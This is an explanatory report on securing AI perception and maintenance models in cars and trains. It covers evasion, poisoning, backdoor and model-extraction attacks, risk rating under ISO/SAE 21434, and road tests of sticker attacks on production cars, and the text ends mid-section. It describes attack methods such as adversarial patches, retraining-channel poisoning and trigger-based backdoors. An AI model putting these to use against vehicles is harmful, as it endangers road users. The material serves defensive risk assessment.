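# Protecting artificial intelligence in cars and trains against attack

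## How cars and trains use AI, and what it means to attack it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in cars and trains consists mostly of machine-learned models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. In a car, these models find lanes, signs and pedestrians in camera images, predict where other road users will go and, increasingly, help to choose the vehicle's path. Railway operators use them for maintenance, among other things. An attacker may try to deceive a model, corrupt it during training or copy it, sometimes while the rest of the vehicle's software works as designed. Ordinary vehicle cybersecurity covers only part of this problem because it concentrates on keeping intruders out of software and networks.

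### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It takes numbers in (the colour values of every pixel in an image, say) and returns numbers (a score for each type of road sign). Engineers call the adjustable numbers weights, and a vision network can have millions of them. With x for the input, w for the weights and y for the output, the model is

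y = f(x; w).

Nobody sets w by hand. In the most common method, supervised learning, the developer collects examples x₁, …, xₙ, people label them with the right answers y₁, …, yₙ, and an algorithm then changes the weights little by little to shrink the average error

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where L, the loss function, measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. Once the model also does well on examples held back from training, the developer usually freezes the weights and installs it.

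What the model has learned about stop signs is spread across its weights rather than written in any line of the program, and engineers have no reliable way to extract it. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues attribute part of the vulnerability of deep neural networks (the many-layered models that dominate computer vision) to training methods based on engineering practice with few theoretical guarantees. A good score on test images shows that the model works well on similar images, but it gives little assurance about an image that someone has deliberately made different.

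### From camera image to brakes

A car approaches a junction with a stop sign while a cyclist comes from the right. The car's camera produces a grid of pixels many times a second. The first stage, perception, turns that grid into a description of the surroundings, typically with a convolutional neural network. The network passes small filters over the image. Its early layers respond to edges and dark patches, deeper layers combine those into more complex patterns, and the last layer returns a score for each class of object. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A detector also draws a box around each object, since the car's response depends on where the object is. Cameras judge distance poorly, so many vehicles combine their images with data from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

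Tracking software then gives the cyclist an identifier and follows them from frame to frame to calculate their speed and heading. Prediction software uses that movement to estimate where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning software computes a trajectory that fits the route, the traffic rules and the predicted movements of everyone else. In this case, the trajectory should end at the stop line. Control software converts the trajectory into braking force and steering angle.

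The order matters for security because an error in one stage passes to the next. If perception mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car may fail to slow down even when prediction, planning and control all work perfectly. A stored map or another sensor may prevent this if it contradicts the camera.

Dede and colleagues found that machine learning was used mostly in perception, and they described its use in planning and control as still in its infancy. Developers have since brought learned models into prediction and planning, and some train a single network to produce a path directly from images. Such a network gives engineers fewer intermediate results to check.

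Other models in the vehicle do not control how it drives. Voice assistants turn speech into commands for navigation or entertainment, and driver-monitoring systems look for signs of drowsiness. The train manufacturer Hitachi Rail uses AI to plan maintenance from sensor data, in a system that runs on more than 2,000 trains, according to Global Railway Review's *Hitachi Rail to deliver driverless trains for Turin*. In traffic management, vehicles and roadside equipment exchange data that a model can use to forecast congestion or adjust signals. Although a maintenance model does not control the train, its errors can leave a worn part in service.

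### How far the automation has come

The usual scale for cars is SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no one to take over as long as it stays within its limits, such as a given area or type of road, and a level 5 car would have no such limits.

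Railways classify automation in grades (GoA). At GoA 0 the driver operates the train on sight. At GoA 1 the driver still drives, but automatic train protection enforces speed limits and stop signals. At GoA 2 the train drives itself between stations with a driver in the cab. At GoA 3 an attendant elsewhere on the train replaces the driver, and GoA 4 needs no staff on board. In *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*, Higgins (2026) describes GoA 2 on a 13-kilometre line in Switzerland. The driver authorises departure once the doors have closed, and the system then controls speed and stops the train at the next station while the driver supervises and can step in. The company planned to use GoA 4 for movements inside its depot by the end of 2026.

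Driverless cars are now an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened to the public in 14 cities by 2 September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles, lists six cities where Tesla also offers driverless rides, including Austin, Dallas and Miami, and mentions Waymo's plans for London and Munich. By 3 December, Waymo had reached 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). But in November the company announced that it was pulling its cars off all US freeways after a number of traffic incidents,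 if a single local report, Fox 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, is correct.

Driverless trains are older than driverless cars and run mostly on metros. Hilotin's *List*, a ranking for Gulf News as of 2025, puts Riyadh first with 176 kilometres, ahead of Dubai and Vancouver. The lengths are more reliable than the ranking, which includes a Toronto line that is only partly automated. São Paulo's Line 4 also runs without drivers, and Taboão em Foco's *Extensão da Linha 4-Amarela até Taboão da Serra terá trens sem maquinista* reports that its planned extension will too.

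These grades do not measure how much AI a train uses. Dubai launched its driverless metro in 2009, before deep learning had transformed computer vision. The metros and the Waldenburg line rely on communications-based train control, in which trains and trackside equipment exchange data and the system uses each train's position to control its movement. Conventional software can do this on a protected track. Unlike a GoA 4 metro, a robotaxi has no signalling system to show whether the road ahead is clear, so it depends on perception.

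### An attack without a break-in

In an ordinary intrusion, an attacker might use a flaw in a car's mobile connection to break into an internal network, then replace software or send a false brake command. To defend against this, the manufacturer authenticates messages, signs its software so that the car can reject altered versions, and monitors the networks for traffic that should not be there.

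Suppose an attacker puts a few stickers on a stop sign so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, cites an experiment in which researchers used black and white stickers to mislead a model that classified road signs. The camera still records the sign accurately, the manufacturer's signed software and installed weights are unchanged, and no false message crosses any network. The attacker has changed only the input, from x to x + δ, choosing δ so that the model's output f(x + δ; w) is a different sign, though a person would still read "stop".

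None of the defences in the previous example would detect this attack. There is also no faulty line of code to correct, since the model's behaviour comes from its weights. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, and that developers adopt many countermeasures because they seem to work in practice.

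One misread sign is limited evidence that an attack can change what a whole vehicle does, because that is harder than changing a model's answer. In 2021, Dede and colleagues knew of attacks on the AI in vehicles only from theory, laboratories and controlled environments.

### The families of attack

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and knows. The stages are training, when an algorithm fits the model's weights, and deployment, when the model processes new inputs. An attacker may control the training data, the model's weights, the source code, or the inputs at deployment, or may have only query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs.

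In an evasion attack, such as the one on the stop sign, the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it returns a wrong output. The attack happens at deployment and requires control over the input, which on a public road may only require being able to reach the sign. Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a very strong assumption, but useful for testing against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to query it, though some recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Attackers can also develop an input using a substitute model of their own and rely on transfer, meaning that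 an input that causes errors in one model tends to cause them in another.

Real attackers may use simpler methods. The taxonomy reports that researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, or tampers with the weights or the training code. Some poisoning makes the model less accurate overall, which the developer's usual accuracy checks will generally catch. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs and is much harder to find. The attacker does not always need to control the labels, because "clean-label" attacks work even when someone else labels the poisoned images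 correctly. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The cases they document, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, involved models that their makers kept updating with outside data. A car maker that retrains its models on footage from its customers' cars could be vulnerable in a similar way.

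A backdoor is a special result of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, then gives the answer the attacker chose. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later work used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker therefore needs access twice, in training to plant the backdoor and at deployment to show the trigger. An attacker who controls the source code may not need to control the data, particularly when a company outsources its training. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a well-chosen trigger hardly ever appears in the test data.

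Model extraction means copying a model's weights or behaviour without permission. Attackers usually extract a deployed model by querying it, but those with physical access to the hardware can also measure side effects of the computation, such as electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from these emissions, although Vassilev and colleagues cite results that, in the general case, exact extraction is impossible and even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. A stolen model has commercial value, and it also gives a black-box attacker close to white-box access, with time to prepare an evasion attack.

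NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, along with attacks that reveal information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. Data reconstruction recovers what the record contained, and property inference reveals a general fact about the set, such as the share of examples with a sensitive attribute. These attacks also take place at the deployment stage, and the attacker often needs only query access to the model. In a vehicle, the obvious concern is a driver-monitoring model trained on video of real people.

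The taxonomy also includes energy-latency attacks, in which inputs make the model use more computing time and power. The attacker needs only query access. These attacks matter for any vehicle that must brake in time, because even a correct output can arrive too late. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers almost 28 metres in a second.

### Safety and security

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from any cause, and security is protection against deliberate interference. In cars and trains the two overlap heavily, since the worst thing an attacker can do is usually to cause an accident. But some security failures, such as someone copying a model or extracting personal data from it, put nobody in immediate danger. Safety can also fail without an attacker, for example when a car drives past a stop sign because snow covers part of it. The NIST taxonomy does not cover failures of that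 kind, and engineers follow separate standards for safety and security.

Snow on a road sign and stickers placed by an attacker both change the pixels the model receives, but engineers have to assess the two risks differently. For snow, a developer can collect winter footage, count the misread signs and estimate how often a fleet will meet one. That kind of estimate doesn't account for an attacker, who looks for a pattern that works, picks the junction where it will do most damage, and can use it again. A failure that occurred once in ten million test images adds little to a safety calculation, but it may be enough for an attacker who can reproduce that image.

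## Deciding what to protect and rating the risk

No manufacturer can defend equally against every attack on its models, so it has to decide which attacks to focus on. Car makers do this with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure in the international standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard rates risk by how easily someone could carry out an attack and how much damage it would do. UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment before a vehicle type can be approved. Safety engineers use a separate procedure, hazard analysis, for harm that nobody intends.

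The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 still applies. In *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the next edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The planned changes include more guidance on TARA and at least two worked examples, so that readers don't treat a single example as a template.

### Defining the item and listing its assets

A car's camera might read speed-limit signs and pass the limit to a speed controller, which adjusts the car's speed to match. The team starts a TARA by defining the item, meaning the components that together perform one vehicle function. In this example, the item includes the camera, the processor that runs the sign-recognition model, the speed controller and the connections between them. The team also notes what the item exchanges data with, such as the stored map and the update server.

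Drawing this boundary is harder for a learned model than for ordinary software. The ISO/SAE standard excludes back-end servers from its scope, although a team may consider them. But the manufacturer uses these servers to collect and label footage and to train the model, so a team that assesses only the vehicle misses attacks on training.

Next, the team lists the assets, meaning anything whose confidentiality, integrity or availability is worth protecting. An ordinary inventory contains firmware, cryptographic keys and network messages, and a learned model adds at least nine more assets.

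| Asset | In the speed-limit example | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Road footage from test cars and customers' cars | Insert misleading scenes, or extract personal data |
| Labels | The limit that a person entered for each sign | Teach the model a wrong limit |
| Training code | Scripts that select and process the examples | Plant a backdoor without editing the stored data |
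| Pretrained weights | A general vision model that the developer adapts | Supply a model that already contains a backdoor |
| Deployed model | The weights file in the car | Replace it, or copy it |
| Thresholds | The score a reading needs before the car acts on it | Let weak misreadings through, or make the car ignore signs |
| Calibration data | Corrections for the camera's lens and position | Make the car apply an exit lane's sign to its own lane |
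| Confidence outputs | The score that accompanies each reading | Use the scores to steer a black-box search for a deceptive pattern |
| Retraining channel | Uploads of doubtful readings, and the updates that follow | Get poisoned examples into the next version |

*A comprehensive study about the current challenges in securing AI systems* (Jilch, 2021) lists 157 risks and threats, sorted by where they arise, from raw data and dataset assembly to the model and its output. A team can follow the same order to check its own inventory for gaps.

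### Stating the damage and the threats

A damage scenario describes a harmful consequence for a road user, which includes pedestrians and vehicle owners as well as drivers. In the example, the car accelerates to 80 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit and hits a pedestrian. A threat scenario specifies which property of which asset an attacker would have to compromise to cause that harm.

Three threats are enough for the example. An attacker could alter a sign so that the car recognises a false speed limit, change the training labels so that the model learns to classify certain 30 signs as 80, or copy the weights, which would breach their confidentiality. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, advise teams to put the attack technique in the attack path rather than the threat scenario, because one threat may have several paths.

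A team can look for threats it has not thought of in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE. Wallace Ruiz recommends it alongside the OWASP AI Exchange, a similar open resource, in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation from the testing company DEKRA. The team still has to work out whether an attacker could use a listed technique against its own camera and what the car would then do.

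### Rating the impact and the feasibility

The standard has four categories of impact (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and four levels, from negligible to severe. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), negligible on the safety scale means no injuries and severe means life-threatening or fatal ones. The doctored sign and the altered labels can both lead to a pedestrian's death, so both are severe.

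Theft of the weights fits the standard's categories less easily, because copying a file does not injure road users. The standard lets an organisation add categories for its own losses, and the example assumes that the manufacturer rates this loss as major. The team should also record the theft as a possible first step towards an attack with a doctored sign.

The team then traces the steps in each attack. To doctor a sign, an attacker develops a pattern, tests it on a car of the same type and attaches it to a real sign. To corrupt the labels, a worker at a labelling contractor learns how the quality checks work and mislabels selected images. To steal the weights, a thief buys a used control unit and defeats the check that blocks access to its memory.

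An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack, but the standard does not prescribe one. The most detailed method adds up points for five factors, and a higher sum means a harder attack. The scale below is from the annex, as Breier and Hou reproduce it. The points for the signs and labels are assumptions for the example. The points for the weights follow Breier and Hou's reference values for a first attacker who disturbs a chip's power supply to get past its memory protection.

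| Factor and points | New doctored sign | Copied doctored sign | Altered labels | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item: public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
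| Window of opportunity: unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment: standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 28 | 1 | 21 | 14 |
| Feasibility: 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | Very low | High | Low | Medium |

The window of opportunity is rated easy for a sign because anyone can walk up to one. It is unlimited for the weights because the buyer of a used unit can work on it at home for as long as they like. The contractor's worker has access only during a project and needs confidential knowledge of the checks. An outsider who had to break into the contractor's systems first would score 10 for the window instead of the worker's 4, raising the sum to 27 and lowering the feasibility to very low. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the most feasible one, so the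 rating here is based on the worker's path.

### From risk value to treatment

The team then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low, 4 at medium and 5 at high, and a major impact gives one less in each case. The new doctored sign therefore scores 2 and the copied one 5. The altered labels and the stolen weights both score 3.

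For each risk, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain it. The manufacturer could avoid the doctored-sign risk by having the car display the limit to the driver without acting on it. Or it could reduce the risk by letting a sign lower the car's speed, but raise it only if the map shows the same limit. An attacker could then no longer make the car speed up with a sign alone, but could still make it slow suddenly on a motorway. The team would have to rate that as a new damage scenario.

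The manufacturer could share the labelling risk with its supplier through a contract that requires the supplier to check its workers' output. If the manufacturer retains the risk of stolen weights because it assumes the chip is hard to read, it records that assumption as a cybersecurity claim. It can then monitor whether the assumption still holds.

### Where the method strains

Both ratings for the doctored sign describe the same sticker. Experts may need months to compute a pattern, but once a photograph or print file is public, anyone can copy it in an afternoon. Some alterations need no computation. Dede and colleagues mention an experiment in which black tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign made Tesla's system read 85. Breier and Hou point out that smart-card certifiers rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not rate the two separately.

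They propose rating the follower from the start, because a vehicle can stay on the road for well over a decade. Under that rule, the doctored sign scores 5 immediately. This may be too harsh if the pattern stops working after each model update, and the rule allows an exception in such cases if the manufacturer can show that an attacker would have to repeat the work.

The point scale also makes the rating sensitive to elapsed time, which scores 4 points for a month and 17 for up to six months. If the first attacker finished within a month, the sum of 28 would drop to 15, and the rating would move from very low to medium. Few teams could reliably estimate how long an attack takes before anyone has tried it.

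The annex's two other methods avoid this estimate at a considerable cost. One considers only how the attacker reaches the target and rates network access as high, adjacent access as medium, local access as low and physical access as very low. A sticker on a road sign fits none of these well, because the attacker never touches the car. A team that files it under physical access gets very low automatically. The other method borrows its formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities:

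E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

Here V stands for the attack vector, C for complexity, P for the privileges required and U for user interaction. For physical access V is 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Since the method rates anything up to 1.05 as very low, Breier and Hou conclude that every physical attack will be rated very low, whether the memory is unprotected or well protected.

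Attacks on models also succeed only some of the time. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, explains that a feasibility rating expresses the attacker's effort, not the probability of an attack. The reasoning is that attackers choose the path that takes the least effort. But suppose a sign altered with a sticker fools one passing car in fifty. A test report might describe the attack as 98 per cent unsuccessful, yet on a street that 200 such cars use each day, it would cause about four misreadings a day. Breier and Hou count repeated attempts as extra elapsed time, which makes sense for someone attacking a chip, but the person who placed the sticker spends no extra time because each passing car is another attempt.

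The standard also assesses one item at a time, and its matrix doesn't account for how many cars share a weakness. A doctored sign affects only the cars that pass it, while altered labels can affect every car that receives the model. Both attacks are severe, but altering the labels gets a lower risk value because it is harder to do. A manufacturer with a million cars on the road could reasonably rate the altered labels as the higher risk.

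### Adapting the analysis to learned models

Some researchers have replaced parts of this expert judgement with measurements. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Volkswagen and the company Neurocat, define scenarios in which a car might use a model, test the model in each one, and estimate the damage its outputs would cause. They then weight the damage by the scenario's likelihood. In the simplest case, with pᵢ for the likelihood of scenario i and Dᵢ for its damage, the risk is

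R = Σ pᵢDᵢ.

This lets a developer compare fog, a change of country and adversarial perturbations in one framework. Its weakness is that a developer can estimate p for fog but not for an attacker who picks the conditions. For attacks, the worst result within a stated limit is therefore more informative than the weighted average.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measure the extent of the damage and the attacker's effort with separate indicators for models in autonomous vehicles. They found no way to express the effort as one number, so an assessor has to interpret four values individually. Interpreting the values separately conflicts with the point table, which lets cheap equipment offset months of work. Having four values also makes the result harder to enter in a risk matrix.

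Kühr and colleagues kept the standard's framework and applied it to published camera attacks. They measured the window of opportunity by the attacker's distance, and gave 0 points for black-box knowledge, 5 for gray-box and 11 for white-box. They left out elapsed time and added a category for whether the attacker controls the outcome. Under this scheme, most attacks with stickers, prints or shaped objects were low risk despite severe or major impacts, because they needed white-box knowledge, special equipment or expertise. Several attacks with lasers and projectors were high risk.

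The low ratings for stickers are less reassuring once a working pattern exists. White-box knowledge adds 11 points, and a total above 13 is enough to rule out high feasibility, but someone who copies a finished pattern doesn't need that knowledge. The ranking also depends on the researchers' own risk formula rather than the standard's example matrix. It is more useful for showing what the first attacker needs than for deciding which attacks to ignore.

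Breier and Hou wrote their rule on evidence for chips, but it also helps with models. A team that gives an attack a very low feasibility rating is claiming that the component resists it, so the team should have evidence before it gives that rating. How strong the evidence must be depends on the attack's impact and on whether a successful attack would affect more than one car. Theft of the weights has a major impact, and the weights are the same in every car, so under this rule the manufacturer would have to test the memory protection on a production-representative unit rather than rely on a supplier's description of the design.

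Software can also do part of this work. Yang, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, built a system called DefenseWeaver that uses large language models to draft attack trees from a description of the components. In four automotive projects, it identified 11 critical attack paths that penetration tests then confirmed. Earlier tools relied on fixed threat libraries, so they could suggest only threats that someone had already entered. DefenseWeaver makes attack paths easier to find, but it does not settle how to score an attack that works one time in fifty.

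### The ENISA and JRC scenarios and later guidance

Dede and colleagues made an early attempt to describe such threats for cars in a 2021 study for ENISA and the Joint Research Centre. The study sets out five hypothetical attacks and gives the impact, ease of detection, risk of a cascade to other vehicles, attack steps and countermeasures for each.

In the first scenario, which is similar to the speed-limit example, someone alters road markings or signs so that the car misreads them. The study rates the impact as medium to high and the cascade risk as low, because the attack affects only passing cars. In the second, an attacker enters through the car's internet-connected head unit and slightly changes the data that the planning model receives. A single such flaw could expose a whole fleet, and nobody watching the road would see anything unusual.

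In the third scenario, an attacker exploits the retraining channel by showing cars a sign that looks like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". The cars stop and report an anomaly, and human reviewers mark the sign as one to ignore. After the next update, the attacker changes a real stop sign to match. In the fourth, an intruder in the manufacturer's servers sends out a false update that stops cars from detecting pedestrians. In the fifth, an attacker jams sensors and communications or fakes satellite positioning signals.

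These scenarios cover more than the vehicle, and the cascade rating adds a factor missing from the standard's matrix. But the study does not rate feasibility or calculate risk values, so a manufacturer could not use it to set priorities. Some of the ratings are also debatable. The poisoning scenario gets only a medium cascade risk, although according to the study the update would affect the entire vulnerable fleet. The low rating for altered signs does not account for the possibility that people elsewhere copy them.

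Later guidance focuses on evidence. Wallace Ruiz recommends adapting TARA to AI threats and proposes a requirement that a laboratory could test: for any adversarial pattern δ no larger than ε, the prediction error on the altered input x + δ must stay below a bound e. At the lower assurance levels, an evaluator would try random changes and public tools, then state-of-the-art attacks designed for the application. The highest levels would require formal or semi-formal arguments. In the speed-limit example, the manufacturer would still have to choose ε, and a limit on small pixel changes may not cover a strip of black tape.

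Standards bodies are filling some of the general gaps. A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that a design should reach once its protections are in place. It was still being published when Breier and Hou wrote. ISO/SAE TR 8477 offers non-binding guidance on verification and validation, for which the 2021 requirements are very general, according to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025). The British standards body BSI now lists TR 8477 as published in 2026.

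### How to recognise a poor analysis

An assessor can use the asset list to find gaps in the analysis. If it contains "camera software" but no labels, thresholds or pretrained weights, the team has probably analysed the control unit and missed the model. If nobody has analysed the training servers because they are outside the standard's scope, no one may be responsible for preventing poisoning.

The ratings are suspect if every physical attack is rated very low, or if the team counts secrecy about the model as protection even though anyone can buy a used unit. Sums just over a boundary should be checked again. Theft of the weights scored 14, one point above the range for a high rating, but Breier and Hou's values for an attacker following a published procedure lower the sum to 8. A good analysis shows how the rating would change if one uncertain factor moved by a level. It also rates damage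 by its consequences, not by how exotic the technique seems.

A risk value of 1 needs particular care, because the ISO/SAE standard allows a team to omit much of its design and validation work for such threats. The assessor should ask what evidence supports the value and who would notice if it changed. New training data, a new supplier or a published attack on a similar model should prompt a reassessment. An analysis that still carries its original date after several retrainings is out of date.

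Finally, a treatment has to interrupt the attack path it is meant to address. Signed software or an encrypted network, for example, does not treat the risk from the doctored sign.

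## Testing whether perception can be deceived

A feasibility rating for an attack on perception is a guess until someone tries the attack. Researchers have tried many, mostly on models they could download and run themselves. Few have tried them on cars on the market, where the attacks worked much less well.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

An evasion attack uses the training loss in the opposite direction. The weights w stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the change δ to the input x that makes the loss as large as possible:

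maximise L(f(x + δ; w), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the right answer, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. A common measure is the biggest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice.

Such small changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels. A simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight wᵢ and add up the results. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the sum then increases it by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. With a million pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and an ε of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the sum rises by 10, which could easily exceed the gap between the scores of two classes. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often respond similarly to small changes around one image.

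An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss, then change the image slightly in that direction and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker has to query the model or develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the target.

A physical attacker can change only the surface of a sticker or sign, not every pixel in a passing car's camera image. The attack is therefore limited by area, with any colour allowed inside the patch and no change outside it. The pattern also has to work in many different images as the car approaches. In images from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 75-centimetre sign is 15 pixels wide at 50 metres and 150 pixels wide at 5 metres. A 3-centimetre detail covers six pixels at 5 metres but less than one at 50 metres, where it blurs into its surroundings. The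 viewing angle, the light and the printer's inks also change how the pattern appears.

Attackers therefore optimise the average result over a range of conditions. With p for the pattern and t for a transformation drawn from a range T of distances, angles and lighting, the problem becomes

maximise E[L(f(t(x, p); w), y)] over p, with t drawn from T,

where E is the average. A pattern that works for one photograph and fails for the next scores badly here.

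### Transfer from one model to another

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well adversarial patches transfer between models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. They computed one patch for each of seven models from 2,975 images, then tested every patch on every model with new images. They scored the results by the average overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect.

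Each patch lowered the score of the model it was made for. BiSeNetV2 scored 0.68 with a patch of random noise and 0.30 with its own patch. SegFormer fell from 0.81 to 0.45, and ICNet only from 0.66 to 0.62. But no patch lowered any other model's score by more than 0.0023, even when the two models were different sizes of the same design, PIDNet.

The experiment may understate what an attacker can achieve, because the team optimised each patch against a single model, while an attacker can use several at once. However, the experiment was easier than a physical attack in one respect. The team scaled the scene before pasting in the patch at a fixed size, so the patch did not have to work at different distances.

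The BiSeNetV2 result is the most useful for testers. Six patches did not lower the model's score, but the seventh cut it by more than half, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Four production cars

Public demonstrations on Tesla cars and Mobileye camera systems in 2019 and 2020 showed that production systems could misread an altered road. In one, black tape on a speed limit sign made a 35 read as an 85. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) also describes a projector that made a vehicle accept fake signs as real. These results are historical, since the systems involved are now at least six years old.

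The best evidence on newer cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They also reviewed six earlier sign attacks that had worked in the physical world, only two of which had been tested on a commercial vehicle, each on a single model.

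The team focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from recognising it. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published methods whose sticker patterns had hidden signs from models other than the one used to compute the pattern. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three, consulted the original researchers and checked their versions against the published results. They then computed patterns using two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the patterns.

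The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. One car could read both stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the others read one type each, so there were five functions to test. With three methods and two detectors, that gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond its normal detection range, and approached at 5 mph. The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

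| Car and sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67 per cent, while the original papers reported an average transfer success of 51.6 per cent. Both worked against the same function in all three runs. One of them was RP2, whose original paper had reported only 18.9 per cent. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, and its inventors had shown it working on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

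Published success rates did not predict which attack would succeed, so a manufacturer can't assume that an attack from the literature will work on its car, or that it will fail.

Three runs per combination are also few enough for chance to affect the results. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the car already has several opportunities to read the sign during each approach. That is plausible, but the success rate for any single combination remains uncertain. They also measured what the car displayed, and no car in the study drove through a junction because of a sticker.

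### A car that remembers signs

The researchers suspected that part of the gap came from the cars' memory. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after a minute. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, so these cars were apparently storing the sign's type and location until they had passed it.

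When a car remembers the signs it has recognised, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise and store it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

Suppose a car has ten such moments during an approach, and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A false sign would almost certainly appear at least once, with a probability of 1 − 0.1¹⁰. Even if the attack had only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each moment, a false sign would appear at least once on about 65 per cent of approaches.

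Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two metrics. They divide the detection distance d into n segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, called hᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for making a sign appear. With v for the car's speed and t for the time it needs to store a sign, the system-level rates are

SysHA = ∏ hᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt)).

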